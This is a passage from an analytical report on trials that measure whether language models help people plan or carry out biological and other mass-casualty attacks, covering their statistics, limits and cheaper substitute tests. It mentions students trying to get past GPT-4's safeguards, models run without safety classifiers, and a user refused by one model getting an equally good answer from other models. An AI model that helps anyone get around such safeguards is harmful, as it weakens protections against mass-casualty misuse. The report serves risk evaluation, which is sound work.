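The results of three extra teams, all with models, suggest that who did the planning mattered more than access to a model. Two teams that knew little about biology or language models received the lowest and third-lowest scores of all 15 teams. A team of language-model specialists received the highest, 5.24, apparently because they read the scientific literature carefully. Their plan also had an easier assessment, since only four experts scored it and it skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point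 on average. No comparable teams worked without a model, so the results don't show whether the models helped these people.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study with more people and much shorter tasks. The study randomly assigned 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Each person answered five questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological threat to releasing it, and typically spent 20–30 minutes on each. The experts given GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students given GPT-4 used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get past its safeguards.

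On 10-point scales, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. The model did not save time, and none of the differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons.

That correction affected the conclusion. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledges that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure. The reason to correct is that, among dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance. But OpenAI itself points out that in a safety test, missing a real danger is a greater concern than raising a false alarm, and it warns against relying on statistical significance alone. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by naming one main measure before collecting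 data, and total accuracy would have been a reasonable choice.

Even if the 0.88-point gain had been statistically significant, it would still have been unclear whether a gain of that size was dangerous. OpenAI treated a score of 8 as a possible level of concern. More people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it on almost every question, but these differences were not statistically significant either. OpenAI concluded that researchers did not yet know how large a gain would have to be to matter.

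The study also left out much of what planning involves. Each question concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a real weapon. Participants therefore never had to choose a route or make the later stages fit the earlier ones. The study tested whether GPT-4 helped people find and write down information, but a model can improve a plan in other ways too.

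### Later trials with stronger models

In 2025, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire biological weapons. According to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, each condition had 8–10 people. The uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

These ratios are much larger than anything in the 2024 studies, but the groups were small and the analysis included no significance test. Suppose people without a model averaged 30 points out of 100, and scores had a standard deviation of 20. With nine people in each group, the 95% margin of error on a difference would be about 20 points. The ratio for Opus 4 would then mean a gain of 46 points, which chance would be unlikely to produce. The ratio for Sonnet 4 would mean a gain of 21 points, only just outside the margin.

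The Amazon and Nemesys trial that Gupta and colleagues describe was far larger. The organisers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable participants across the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, although the published group sizes add up to 531. Each of the three groups described earlier had 35 to 49 people per field. Everyone planned for six hours with either a search engine or the model, and one of the search-engine groups had four more hours on a second day to revise its plans with the model.

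At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan, and the organisers brought in another expert when two scores were far apart. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant after correction and equal at least 10% of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. This rule reduces the risk of false alarms but makes a real effect easier to miss. If each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gain and the two were independent, both would detect it only 64% of the time.

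The table shows the results for plans that people wrote or revised with the model. In the nuclear field, "delivery" refers to getting stolen material to its destination, not to the use of a weapon.

| Field | Material uplift | Model's instruction rated expert-level | Chance of delivery (technical experts) | Chance of delivery (operational experts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 23% |
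| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 25% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 25% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 14% |

Good instruction did not reliably lead to better plans. In the chemical field, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better, yet the plans showed no material uplift. Perhaps people with a search engine found much the same information, or people with the model did not use its advice well. Grading only the model's answers would have given similar results in the chemical and radiological fields, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift.

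The trial's evidence about revising plans is weaker than its evidence about writing them. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without the model, so any improvement could have come from the model or from four more hours of work. The comparison of plans written from scratch doesn't have this problem, and the radiological plans showed significant technical gains in that comparison. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a further test.

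The US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that its investigators had obtained largely viable attack plans with help from four popular chatbots. However, it did not test whether the chatbots offered an advantage over web search, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

### Whether a better grade means a better plan

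People who count better planning as uplift argue that early mistakes waste the most effort. Someone who chooses an unworkable route may spend months on it before finding out, and all that work may be useless. In a small example from RAND's study, the team that scored 1.25 for biology had built the rest of its plan on inaccurate biological assumptions, so its fairly good operational work was of little use. Early advice can also persuade someone to start. Novices in the later cyber trial seemed to gain most from AI at the beginning of an attack.

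However, the RAND team made its mistake even though it had a model. Confident but wrong advice about which route to take could waste months of a novice's time, and the novice would be poorly placed to notice the error. In the weather balloon example, a model that picked the right design only 20% of the time would be worse than choosing at random. The argument therefore applies only if a model's advice about routes is better than what the person would have found without it.

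The scoring method also affects how much early help seems to matter. In OpenAI's study, anyone who missed a preliminary step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps in that part of the answer. Gupta and colleagues told their experts to score each stage as though all the earlier ones had succeeded, and to consider the plan as a whole only at the end. Help that prevents an early mistake can therefore raise the score a lot under OpenAI's method, while under Gupta and colleagues' method it raises the score for one stage and perhaps the overall rating.

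The opposing argument is that a plan can look good to graders and still fail in practice. Expert graders can spot a missing step or a wrong quantity, but they can't tell whether a particular person with particular equipment would get the procedure to work. Nobody carried out the plans in these trials, and Mouton and colleagues expected carrying out an attack to be more complex than planning it. If most attackers fail at work that no plan describes, plans with higher grades may barely change how many succeed.

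Graders may also reward good writing. Language models produce long, orderly answers, while people using only the internet don't always write down every detail they find. OpenAI suggested that this might explain the higher completeness scores. Gupta and colleagues tried to limit this effect by telling experts not to mark down a plan for using brief bullet points if it covered the necessary steps. They also removed phrases that revealed the use of a model, though an experienced reader might still have recognised its style.

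Polished writing can't explain every result. If RAND's experts rewarded it, that should have helped the teams with models, but those teams scored slightly lower. Such a bias is a more serious concern for trials that found gains, such as Anthropic's.

Experts can disagree widely about the same plans. In the Amazon and Nemesys trial, technical experts gave the model-assisted biological plans a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties on average, while operational experts gave them 19.6%. The operational experts may have been less able to see technical mistakes, or the technical experts may have been too strict. Both groups were judging the whole plan, so a developer's view of the danger could depend on which experts it asked. In RAND's study, the formal discussion changed the scores by more than twice the difference between the scores of teams with and without models.

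Written instructions are still hard to assess when the grading is automated. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used an automated grader to score a model's instructions for common laboratory procedures. The researchers found the instructions relevant but said that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study. They also had trouble writing scoring rules that properly covered the order of steps and clarity, both of which affect whether someone can follow a plan.

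### Carrying out graded plans on safe tasks

Researchers could settle much of this by testing whether plans with higher grades work better when carried out. They would need a safe proxy task, such as growing a harmless organism to a set standard or breaking into a simulated network, because they cannot let anyone carry out a plan for a weapon. The task should offer several possible routes, including some that look promising but fail, and mistakes in ordering or timing should worsen the result. Without these features, the test would miss the parts of planning where a model might help most.

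People would write plans either with a model or with ordinary tools, and experts would grade them without knowing which plans were written with the model. To test whether fluent writing affected the grades, an editor could rewrite a copy of each plan in a standard format without changing its content, and a separate group of experts could grade the copies. If the advantage of the model-assisted plans shrank, the first group had probably been rewarding style.

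Other people would then carry out the original plans without a model. Researchers would assign the plans at random to people of similar skill, so that a plan would not look better just because a capable person wrote it. They would record whether each attempt succeeded, how long it took, how much material it used and where it went wrong. With about 85 plans, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.3 between a plan's grade and how well it worked.

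If model-assisted plans received higher grades but worked no better, developers would have good reason to discount gains in planning trials. If the plans led to more successes, or to the same number in much less time, planning help would count as uplift even when the model could not do any of the work. If trained technicians succeeded more often with the plans but novices did not, that would suggest the plans were sound but novices lacked the skill to follow them.

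Real attackers can also change their plans when something goes wrong, so some participants should carry out their own plans and keep using the tools they had while planning. If the model helped these participants much more than it helped people who received a finished plan, most of its value would come from helping them adjust the plan during the work, which none of the planning trials measured.

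Cybersecurity is an easier place to start testing plans than biology, because researchers can reset a simulated network and run hundreds of plans at little expense. The results might not carry over to biology, where following a plan takes physical skill and a single attempt can take weeks, so biological plans would need separate tests.

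## What null and small results in uplift trials show

Active Site's eight-week laboratory trial found no statistically significant difference in completion rates between novices with and without models. This null result could mean that the models gave no help, or that they helped but the trial was too small to detect it. The effects that the data rule out show how far each explanation could be right.

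### Active Site's laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were novices with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some biology questions.

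The five tasks used harmless materials to test skills that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series of steps: keeping human cells alive (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocol, and had to work out which materials to use. They could make as many attempts as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which participants had used a model.

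Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but the trial's main measure was completion of the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

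### What the intervals exclude

The risk ratio, the completion rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The interval is consistent with models having no effect or doubling the completion rate. It excludes their raising it to more than about 2.6 times the rate without them or lowering it by more than about three-quarters.

The interval around the ratio is this wide because so few people completed the sequence. If two more people with models and one fewer person without them had done so, the ratio would have been about 1.5.

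Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them, which would have given it a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But 6.6% of people without models finished. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

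The trial ruled out the absolute gain that many specialists expected. In a companion survey, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would finish without models and 27% with them, a gain of 15 percentage points. The published counts imply a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 points worse with models to 7 points better, which excludes that gain. The results do not exclude the predicted 2.25-fold increase in the success rate, because the rate without models was much lower than the forecasters expected.

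Cell culture provided a more sensitive comparison, because more than half of each group succeeded. The success rate was 68.8% for people with models and 55.3% for people without them, a gain of 13.6 points before rounding. The counts are compatible with anything from about 2 points worse to 29 points better, so this result cannot rule out a large benefit. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025).

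That last result calls for caution because it leaves out 25 people, although almost equal numbers came from each group. Hong and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit, and did not correct for testing several tasks. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. But people with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, which is consistent with the models helping somewhat on this task.

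After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions are right. A gain above 2.6-fold is therefore unlikely, as is a loss of more than about a quarter, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect. They estimated an 85.5% probability of at least some gain.

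This upper limit applies to a single task, though it happens to match the one for the core sequence, where the pooled estimate was 1.32-fold (0.69 to 2.35). Smaller gains on several tasks can multiply into a larger gain on the whole sequence. Both estimates are less reliable than the planned analysis because the researchers chose the method after low completion rates had weakened their original tests.

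People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry through the task. Still, the pattern suggests that models helped people start the work and get further with it.

Even with these uncertainties, the trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly improve what novices could do in a laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in a post for METR (2026) that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Inferring a large uplift for novices from that score would have been a mistake. Righetti says the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

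Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find cell culture difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it with only the internet. This supports SecureBio's view that people can learn some basic laboratory skills in weeks. However, very few people in that group completed all three core tasks, even though they had a laboratory and materials provided.

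### Bad advice in the cloning task

The cloning task was the only one of the five on which people with models did worse. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis in which SecureBio and RAND examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with models to look for the reason.

Before assembling anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method of joining them. They could make both choices at a computer, where one would expect a model to be most useful. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the laboratory bench.

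Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, so the reanalysis instead recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

| Participants with models | Number |
|---|---|
| Assigned to use models | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Thirty-one people used the wrong DNA or method in their last attempt, and only 17 failed after getting both right. Of the 29 people whose choices could have worked, 12 succeeded (41%), about twice the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

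This means that bad advice, and not only poor manual skill, explains part of the failure. The transcripts show that the models often gave wrong advice. Joe Torres, another of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A more accurate model could prevent such mistakes without improving anyone's dexterity. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the original 77 would have completed the task instead of 12.

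That estimate is probably too high, because 41% is an upper estimate of how often people succeed at the bench. The 29 who made the right choices may also have been more careful or capable than the others, who might have failed more often even with good advice. Using only the last attempt could raise the figure too, because someone who chose correctly, made a manual error and then switched to the wrong DNA would count as having chosen wrongly.

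Even with a 41% success rate, more than half of the well-informed attempts failed, so hands-on skill was still a bottleneck. People without models requested the right materials at a similar rate and completed the task slightly more often, so the reanalysis does not show that the models made people much worse at cloning. The models mainly failed to provide help that a better model might have given.

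Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that 2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts, which matters for novices, who may not know what information to provide. The researchers think that future trials could therefore find greater uplift. These results concern the models' advice, though, and people would still have to follow it and do the laboratory work.

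In this case, the models failed at a computer-based step, and novices got no uplift from using them. A test of that step alone would have predicted the novices' gains better than the models' high scores on general virology questions did.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein, a task that took about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

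Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. The success rate was three times as high with o1, but if the model made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, at least three of them would land in the o1 group by chance about 26% of the time. With groups this small, the difference is statistically significant only if at least four more people succeed with the model than without it.

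After a second attempt, four of the five people with o1 had succeeded. The paper gives the final total for the group without o1 as three of five, but its account of the two attempts adds up to only two successes. Experts helped participants who got stuck, so the later results partly reflect that help.

The pilot was more useful for seeing how people worked with a model. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. o1 seemed not to have this problem, but its answers were so long and detailed that reading them slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that people and circumstances vary too much for formal hypothesis testing to make much sense in uplift studies, and that researchers should aim to describe in detail where and how models help.

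This goes too far if a developer wants to use a trial to argue that a model is safe. Variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them and assign them at random, and a description of ten people cannot rule out a large effect. Descriptions are still useful alongside a larger trial, as the reanalysis of the cloning task showed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without a model, because a task that everyone can do leaves no room for improvement. Active Site's core sequence met that standard but was still insensitive to uplift, because almost nobody completed it with a model either. A trial is most informative when people usually fail without a model but could plausibly succeed with one. Researchers may not know in advance which tasks these are, so they need a pilot study with enough novices to estimate how hard each task is.

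They also recommend dividing the work into segments and letting people try each one even if they failed the one before, so that every participant would provide evidence about every segment, including the late ones. Active Site did this only in part. For example, people had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so differences in virus production could partly reflect who got that far.

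### How small a gain a trial should be able to exclude

Researchers can conclude little about safety from a non-significant result until someone has decided how large a gain would be worrying. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing this smallest effect of concern before the trial and recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting it, rather than the 80% that behavioural researchers often accept. They want the higher standard because, like OpenAI, they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

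As an example, they suggest a fivefold gain as the threshold. Starting from Active Site's 6.6%, a trial would need about 57 people in each group to meet their standard, so Active Site recruited enough. To detect a doubling to 13.2% with the same reliability, it would have needed about 530 people in each group, seven times as many as it had. The trial already cost $1.9 million, and Righetti says a team of four took more than a year to set it up.

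Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend equivalence tests when a trial finds no significant difference. In a conventional test, researchers assume that the model has no effect and look for evidence against that. A small or badly run trial will often find none, and a developer may then present the result as reassuring. In an equivalence test, researchers assume that the effect is large enough to matter and need evidence to reject that. A small trial usually can't provide that evidence, so a developer is unlikely to get a reassuring result by running one.

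The standard method for showing that an effect is negligible uses two one-sided tests, and researchers must reject both a large fall and a large gain in people's performance. A large fall would not be a concern for misuse, so only the test for a large gain matters. This test checks whether the upper end of the confidence interval lies below the smallest gain of concern.

Active Site's result passes or fails such a check depending on the threshold. The table uses the upper ends of the 95% intervals for the core sequence, which are 2.62-fold and about 7 percentage points.

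| Smallest gain of concern | Does the trial exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Five times as likely to finish | Yes |
| Twice as likely to finish | No |
| 15 percentage points | Yes |
| 5 percentage points | No |

The right choice among these thresholds depends partly on how many people try the task and how much damage each success does, so statistics alone cannot settle it. Doubling a one in 100,000 chance of success may matter little if ten people try and a good deal if 10,000 do. If researchers choose a threshold after the trial, they can pick one that makes the result look reassuring or alarming.

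Other null results also fail to rule out uplift. RAND's 2024 planning trial could not rule out a modest gain. In the later cyber trial, so few people finished the harder attacks that the trial could easily have missed a large relative gain.

### Whether novices or skilled users should be tested

Active Site tested novices, but some people think trials should concentrate on skilled users, who may benefit from a new model earlier. A model may help trained people get past their bottlenecks for a year or more before it can guide a novice through a whole procedure, so on this view a novice trial would reveal the risk too late.

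The cloning task shows why skilled users would not always gain from a model. A trained molecular biologist would probably have noticed that a model was recommending the wrong DNA, but could also have chosen the right DNA without one. Skilled users are more likely to gain from help with problems that are hard for them too, such as designing something new, which Active Site's tasks did not include.

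The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million wants to carry out a biological attack, in a country with 100 million untrained people and 100,000 trained biologists. On average, 100 of the untrained people and 0.1 of the biologists would want to attack. In an earlier example, a model raised the chance of success by 0.8 percentage points for a novice and by 40 for a scientist with a laboratory. With those gains, the model would add an average of 0.8 successful attacks by novices and 0.04 by biologists.

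In this example, novices account for 20 times as many extra attacks as biologists, but only because attackers are equally common in both groups. Past cases give some reason to doubt that this is true in reality. Aum Shinrikyo's members included people with graduate training in science, and US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a researcher at an army biodefence laboratory. If would-be attackers were more than 20 times as common among biologists as among novices, biologists would account for more of the extra attacks. A trained person might also cause more damage with each successful attack.

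These arguments support testing both groups, since a null result for one is weak evidence about the other. Hong and colleagues found no sign that biology experience affected how much people gained from models in the cell culture task. But all their participants were novices, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of skill.

Trials with skilled users are harder to run. METR's post notes that teams of experts are difficult to recruit and that success in original research is difficult to define, and it urges researchers to begin testing designs for such trials now. Experts also differ a lot. The difference in performance between a postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty may be large enough to hide any effect of the model.

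Researchers can reduce this problem with a crossover design, in which each person does one task with a model and a similar task without it. The study of computer-based biology tasks used a version of this design with its ten participants. Half the participants should start with the model and half without it, so that practice doesn't favour one condition. The two tasks also have to be equally difficult. People who start with the model may learn a technique from it and use it again when working alone, which would raise their unaided performance and make the model look less useful than it was.

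### Motivation, training, refusals and newer models

Participants in Active Site's trial received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study protocol. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, but a determined attacker might work longer hours and put up with more failures. Participants also could not study the tasks at home, contact anyone for help or continue after eight weeks.

If participants had tried harder, success rates would probably have risen in both groups, but it is hard to predict which group would have gained more. A determined person without a model might read more papers or watch more videos, while one with a model might learn to ask it better questions. Either way, more completions would have made the trial better able to detect a difference between the groups.

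Everyone in the trial received four hours of training in using models. Yet 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, although a model can comment on a photograph of cells or equipment. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to use the models effectively, and that novices who were more proficient with them might achieve more.

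Participants who used models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. This is some evidence that more use would not have helped, but participants chose how much to use the models. Those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. To find out whether training matters, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to receive much more of it.

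Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, so refusals could make the effect smaller outside the trial. That would not apply to someone using an open-weight model without safeguards.

Models still vary a great deal in what they refuse. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to explain how a technique for preparing clinical samples works. Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered the same question. A molecular biologist gave the best two open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. This was one question with one grader, but it suggests that a user refused by one model can sometimes get an equally good answer from another.

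The trial also simplified some of the work. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and participants did not have to combine their results into one continuous project. An attacker would have to do all of this, with or without a model, so the completion rates may be higher than they would be in real attempts. A model might also help with these tasks, which the trial did not measure.

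The most important limitation of the result now is the age of the models. Companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and GPT-5 became available to participants with about two weeks left. The null result applies to the models participants used, and its upper limit of 2.6-fold may not hold for models that give novices better advice. A developer who cites the trial in support of a 2026 model has to assume that the model helps novices no more than mid-2025 models did, and the reanalysis gives good reason to doubt this for cloning.

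## Whether cheaper tests can stand in for human trials

A developer could avoid relying on results from old models by running a new human trial for each release, but few would try. Active Site's trial, for example, took more than a year to set up and cost about $12,400 per participant, and most of the models it used had successors before the results came out. Evaluators therefore look for cheaper tests that might provide the same information.

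### Why trials are slow and hard to interpret

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the interview study described earlier, is the main account of these difficulties. It sorts nine problems by the kind of validity each threatens. Construct validity is whether a study measures what its designers intended. Internal validity is whether the model caused the difference between the groups, and external validity is whether the result holds for other people and settings.

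They think only one of the nine problems is specific to language models, which is that a company can change the model during the study. One interviewee, who was planning a cybersecurity study, said that a model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the team could no longer get the earlier version. If all participants receive such a change at once, the groups are still comparable, but the trial measures the effect of a changing system. If they receive it at different times, the trial no longer tests a single treatment.

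Recruitment limits what researchers can learn from trials about skilled users. An interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much, and virologists and professional hackers are expensive too. Ethical requirements also add work, because participants can't carry out a real attack and even a harmless substitute needs precautions. For Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues got ethics board approval, gave participants laboratory safety training and had outside experts assess the risks of publishing.

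Human trials can understate uplift, for example when people in the control group cheat by using AI. Four of the 76 people in Active Site's control group reported occasionally using AI to study, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. One interviewee pointed out that someone new to AI may get little from a model today and much more after six months of practice. A trial also covers only the route to harm that its designers chose, so a null result for one route doesn't rule out uplift on another.

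### Troubleshooting questions

Question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test measure whether a model can give practical laboratory advice, including advice that is hard to find in writing. They are closer to measuring what a user needs than tests of whether an agent can finish a task, because a person can ask for advice about a single problem.

Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because of their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, questions about protocols and a set of cloning scenarios. But cloning was the one task on which people with models did worse than people without them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the questions make the models look more helpful than they are because experts write them, using the right technical terms. A novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. Some skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination,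 may also be easier to learn from a video than from text.

Including people in the test does not solve the problem if the task is still answering questions. Zhang and colleagues found that novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with only the internet and 27.7% with models, a 5.4-fold gain. Active Site used models of the same generation, and its results rule out a gain above about 2.6-fold in completing the core laboratory tasks. The two studies recruited different novices, but the gap suggests that a large gain in answering questions need not carry over to laboratory work.

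A model's score when working alone can poorly predict how well people answer the same questions with its help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone did better on the molecular biology test than on the human pathogen test, but novices using models did much worse on the molecular biology test than on the pathogen test.

### Agents scored by step or given hints

Scoring an agent step by step shows where it might help a given user. But this scoring cannot cover manual work, and it does not show whether a person could understand and continue what the agent has done.

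Progress through the steps can also differ from final success. In Active Site's trial, people with models tended to get further through the tasks than people without them, but slightly fewer completed the core sequence. An evaluator who saw only the step scores might have expected the models to raise the completion rate.

An agent given expert hints is a stand-in for a model directed by a skilled user. The Cybench and AutoPenBench results showed that help can raise an agent's score slightly or a great deal, depending on the test and the kind of help. The person who writes the hints usually knows the solution, so the hints may contain knowledge a real user lacks.

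Evaluators could reduce this problem by writing hints of increasing detail, from "check your last result" to the name of the technique, and recording the least detailed one that leads to success. They could then ask people of the relevant skill level, who had not seen the solution, what advice they would have given at that point. Even then, the test would have no unaided baseline.

### Experts who judge the model's help

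Some developers ask experts to rate a model's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Google had experts judge whether two Gemini systems could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Experts learn more by working with a model on a realistic problem than by rating its answers, because they can ask follow-up questions and see whether it corrects its mistakes. They can also notice kinds of help that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

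However, experts who only use the model have no direct comparison with what they would have done without it. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar criticism of red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful output from a model. These exercises often end when the harmful output appears, before anyone finds out whether a person could use it.

People's impressions of a model's help can be wrong. Between the second and eighth weeks of Active Site's trial, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful kind of help. Yet after analyzing the responses, the researchers suggested that correcting major errors might account for more of the gain than the explanations participants valued most.

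Experienced people can misjudge a model's help too, as the software developers in METR's trial did. An expert judging a model on behalf of novices may also overrate advice that a novice couldn't follow, or dismiss a basic explanation that would have got a novice past an obstacle.

### Simulated novices

Evaluators can also have a language model play an untrained user and converse with the model under test. This tests the back-and-forth that a fixed set of questions leaves out, and evaluators can repeat it cheaply for every version of the model.

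*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, so the agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people.

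Some simulators nevertheless came close on success rates. When GPT-4o played the user, the agent's success rate differed from its rate with real people by about 10 percentage points on average across levels of difficulty, compared with about 8 between groups of real people. Unlike a customer who wants to change a flight, however, a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask.

A person's limited knowledge is harder to imitate than their politeness, because the simulator has to avoid using information it has. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier findings that simulated participants answer more accurately than people and that models playing characters reveal knowledge the characters should not have. *ChatBench* (2025) describes a simulator that could not reproduce human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would answer questions with a model's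 help. Fine-tuning it on real conversations brought its results closer to people's.

This error can hide uplift as well as exaggerate it. Suppose real novices succeed 5% of the time alone and 20% with a model, a fourfold gain. A simulated novice that knows too much might succeed 20% of the time alone and 30% with the model, a gain of only 1.5-fold.

Researchers need human results to correct such errors. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines when simulated outcomes can be used to estimate an effect on people, and its method uses an experiment with both simulated and human outcomes. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the simulation matched the rough trend but exaggerated the results. It still helped the researchers prepare their human experiment. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees similarly proposed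 using simulated participants in a pilot study to expose badly designed tasks, to complement human participants rather than replace them.

### Structured forecasts

Experts can also forecast what a trial would find. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results of Active Site's trial were known. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). The table compares their median forecasts for the core laboratory tasks with the results.

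| | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the actual success rates, and virologists' were furthest away. But the ratio between the virologists' two median predictions was closest to the trial's ratio, so which group did best depends on whether a developer wants to know the success rates or the ratio between them. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about which kind of expertise matters more.

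The forecasts in all three rows overestimate the gain, but a developer can't assume that forecasts will always be too high. After learning the result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predictions may be too low, because the forecasters may have relied too heavily on the first trial given how much newer models have improved at the cloning advice.

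Forecasts may be more useful for deciding how much a trial result would matter. The forecasters gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. They raised this to 0.7% if a new trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. Nobody can check these estimates yet, but they could help researchers choose the smallest gain a trial should be able to detect.

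### Short trials on single steps

A short trial compares people with and without the model on one bottleneck step, such as choosing materials or diagnosing a failed reaction. It is the closest substitute for a full trial because it has human users and a control group. It takes less of the participants' time, so researchers can recruit skilled users more easily.

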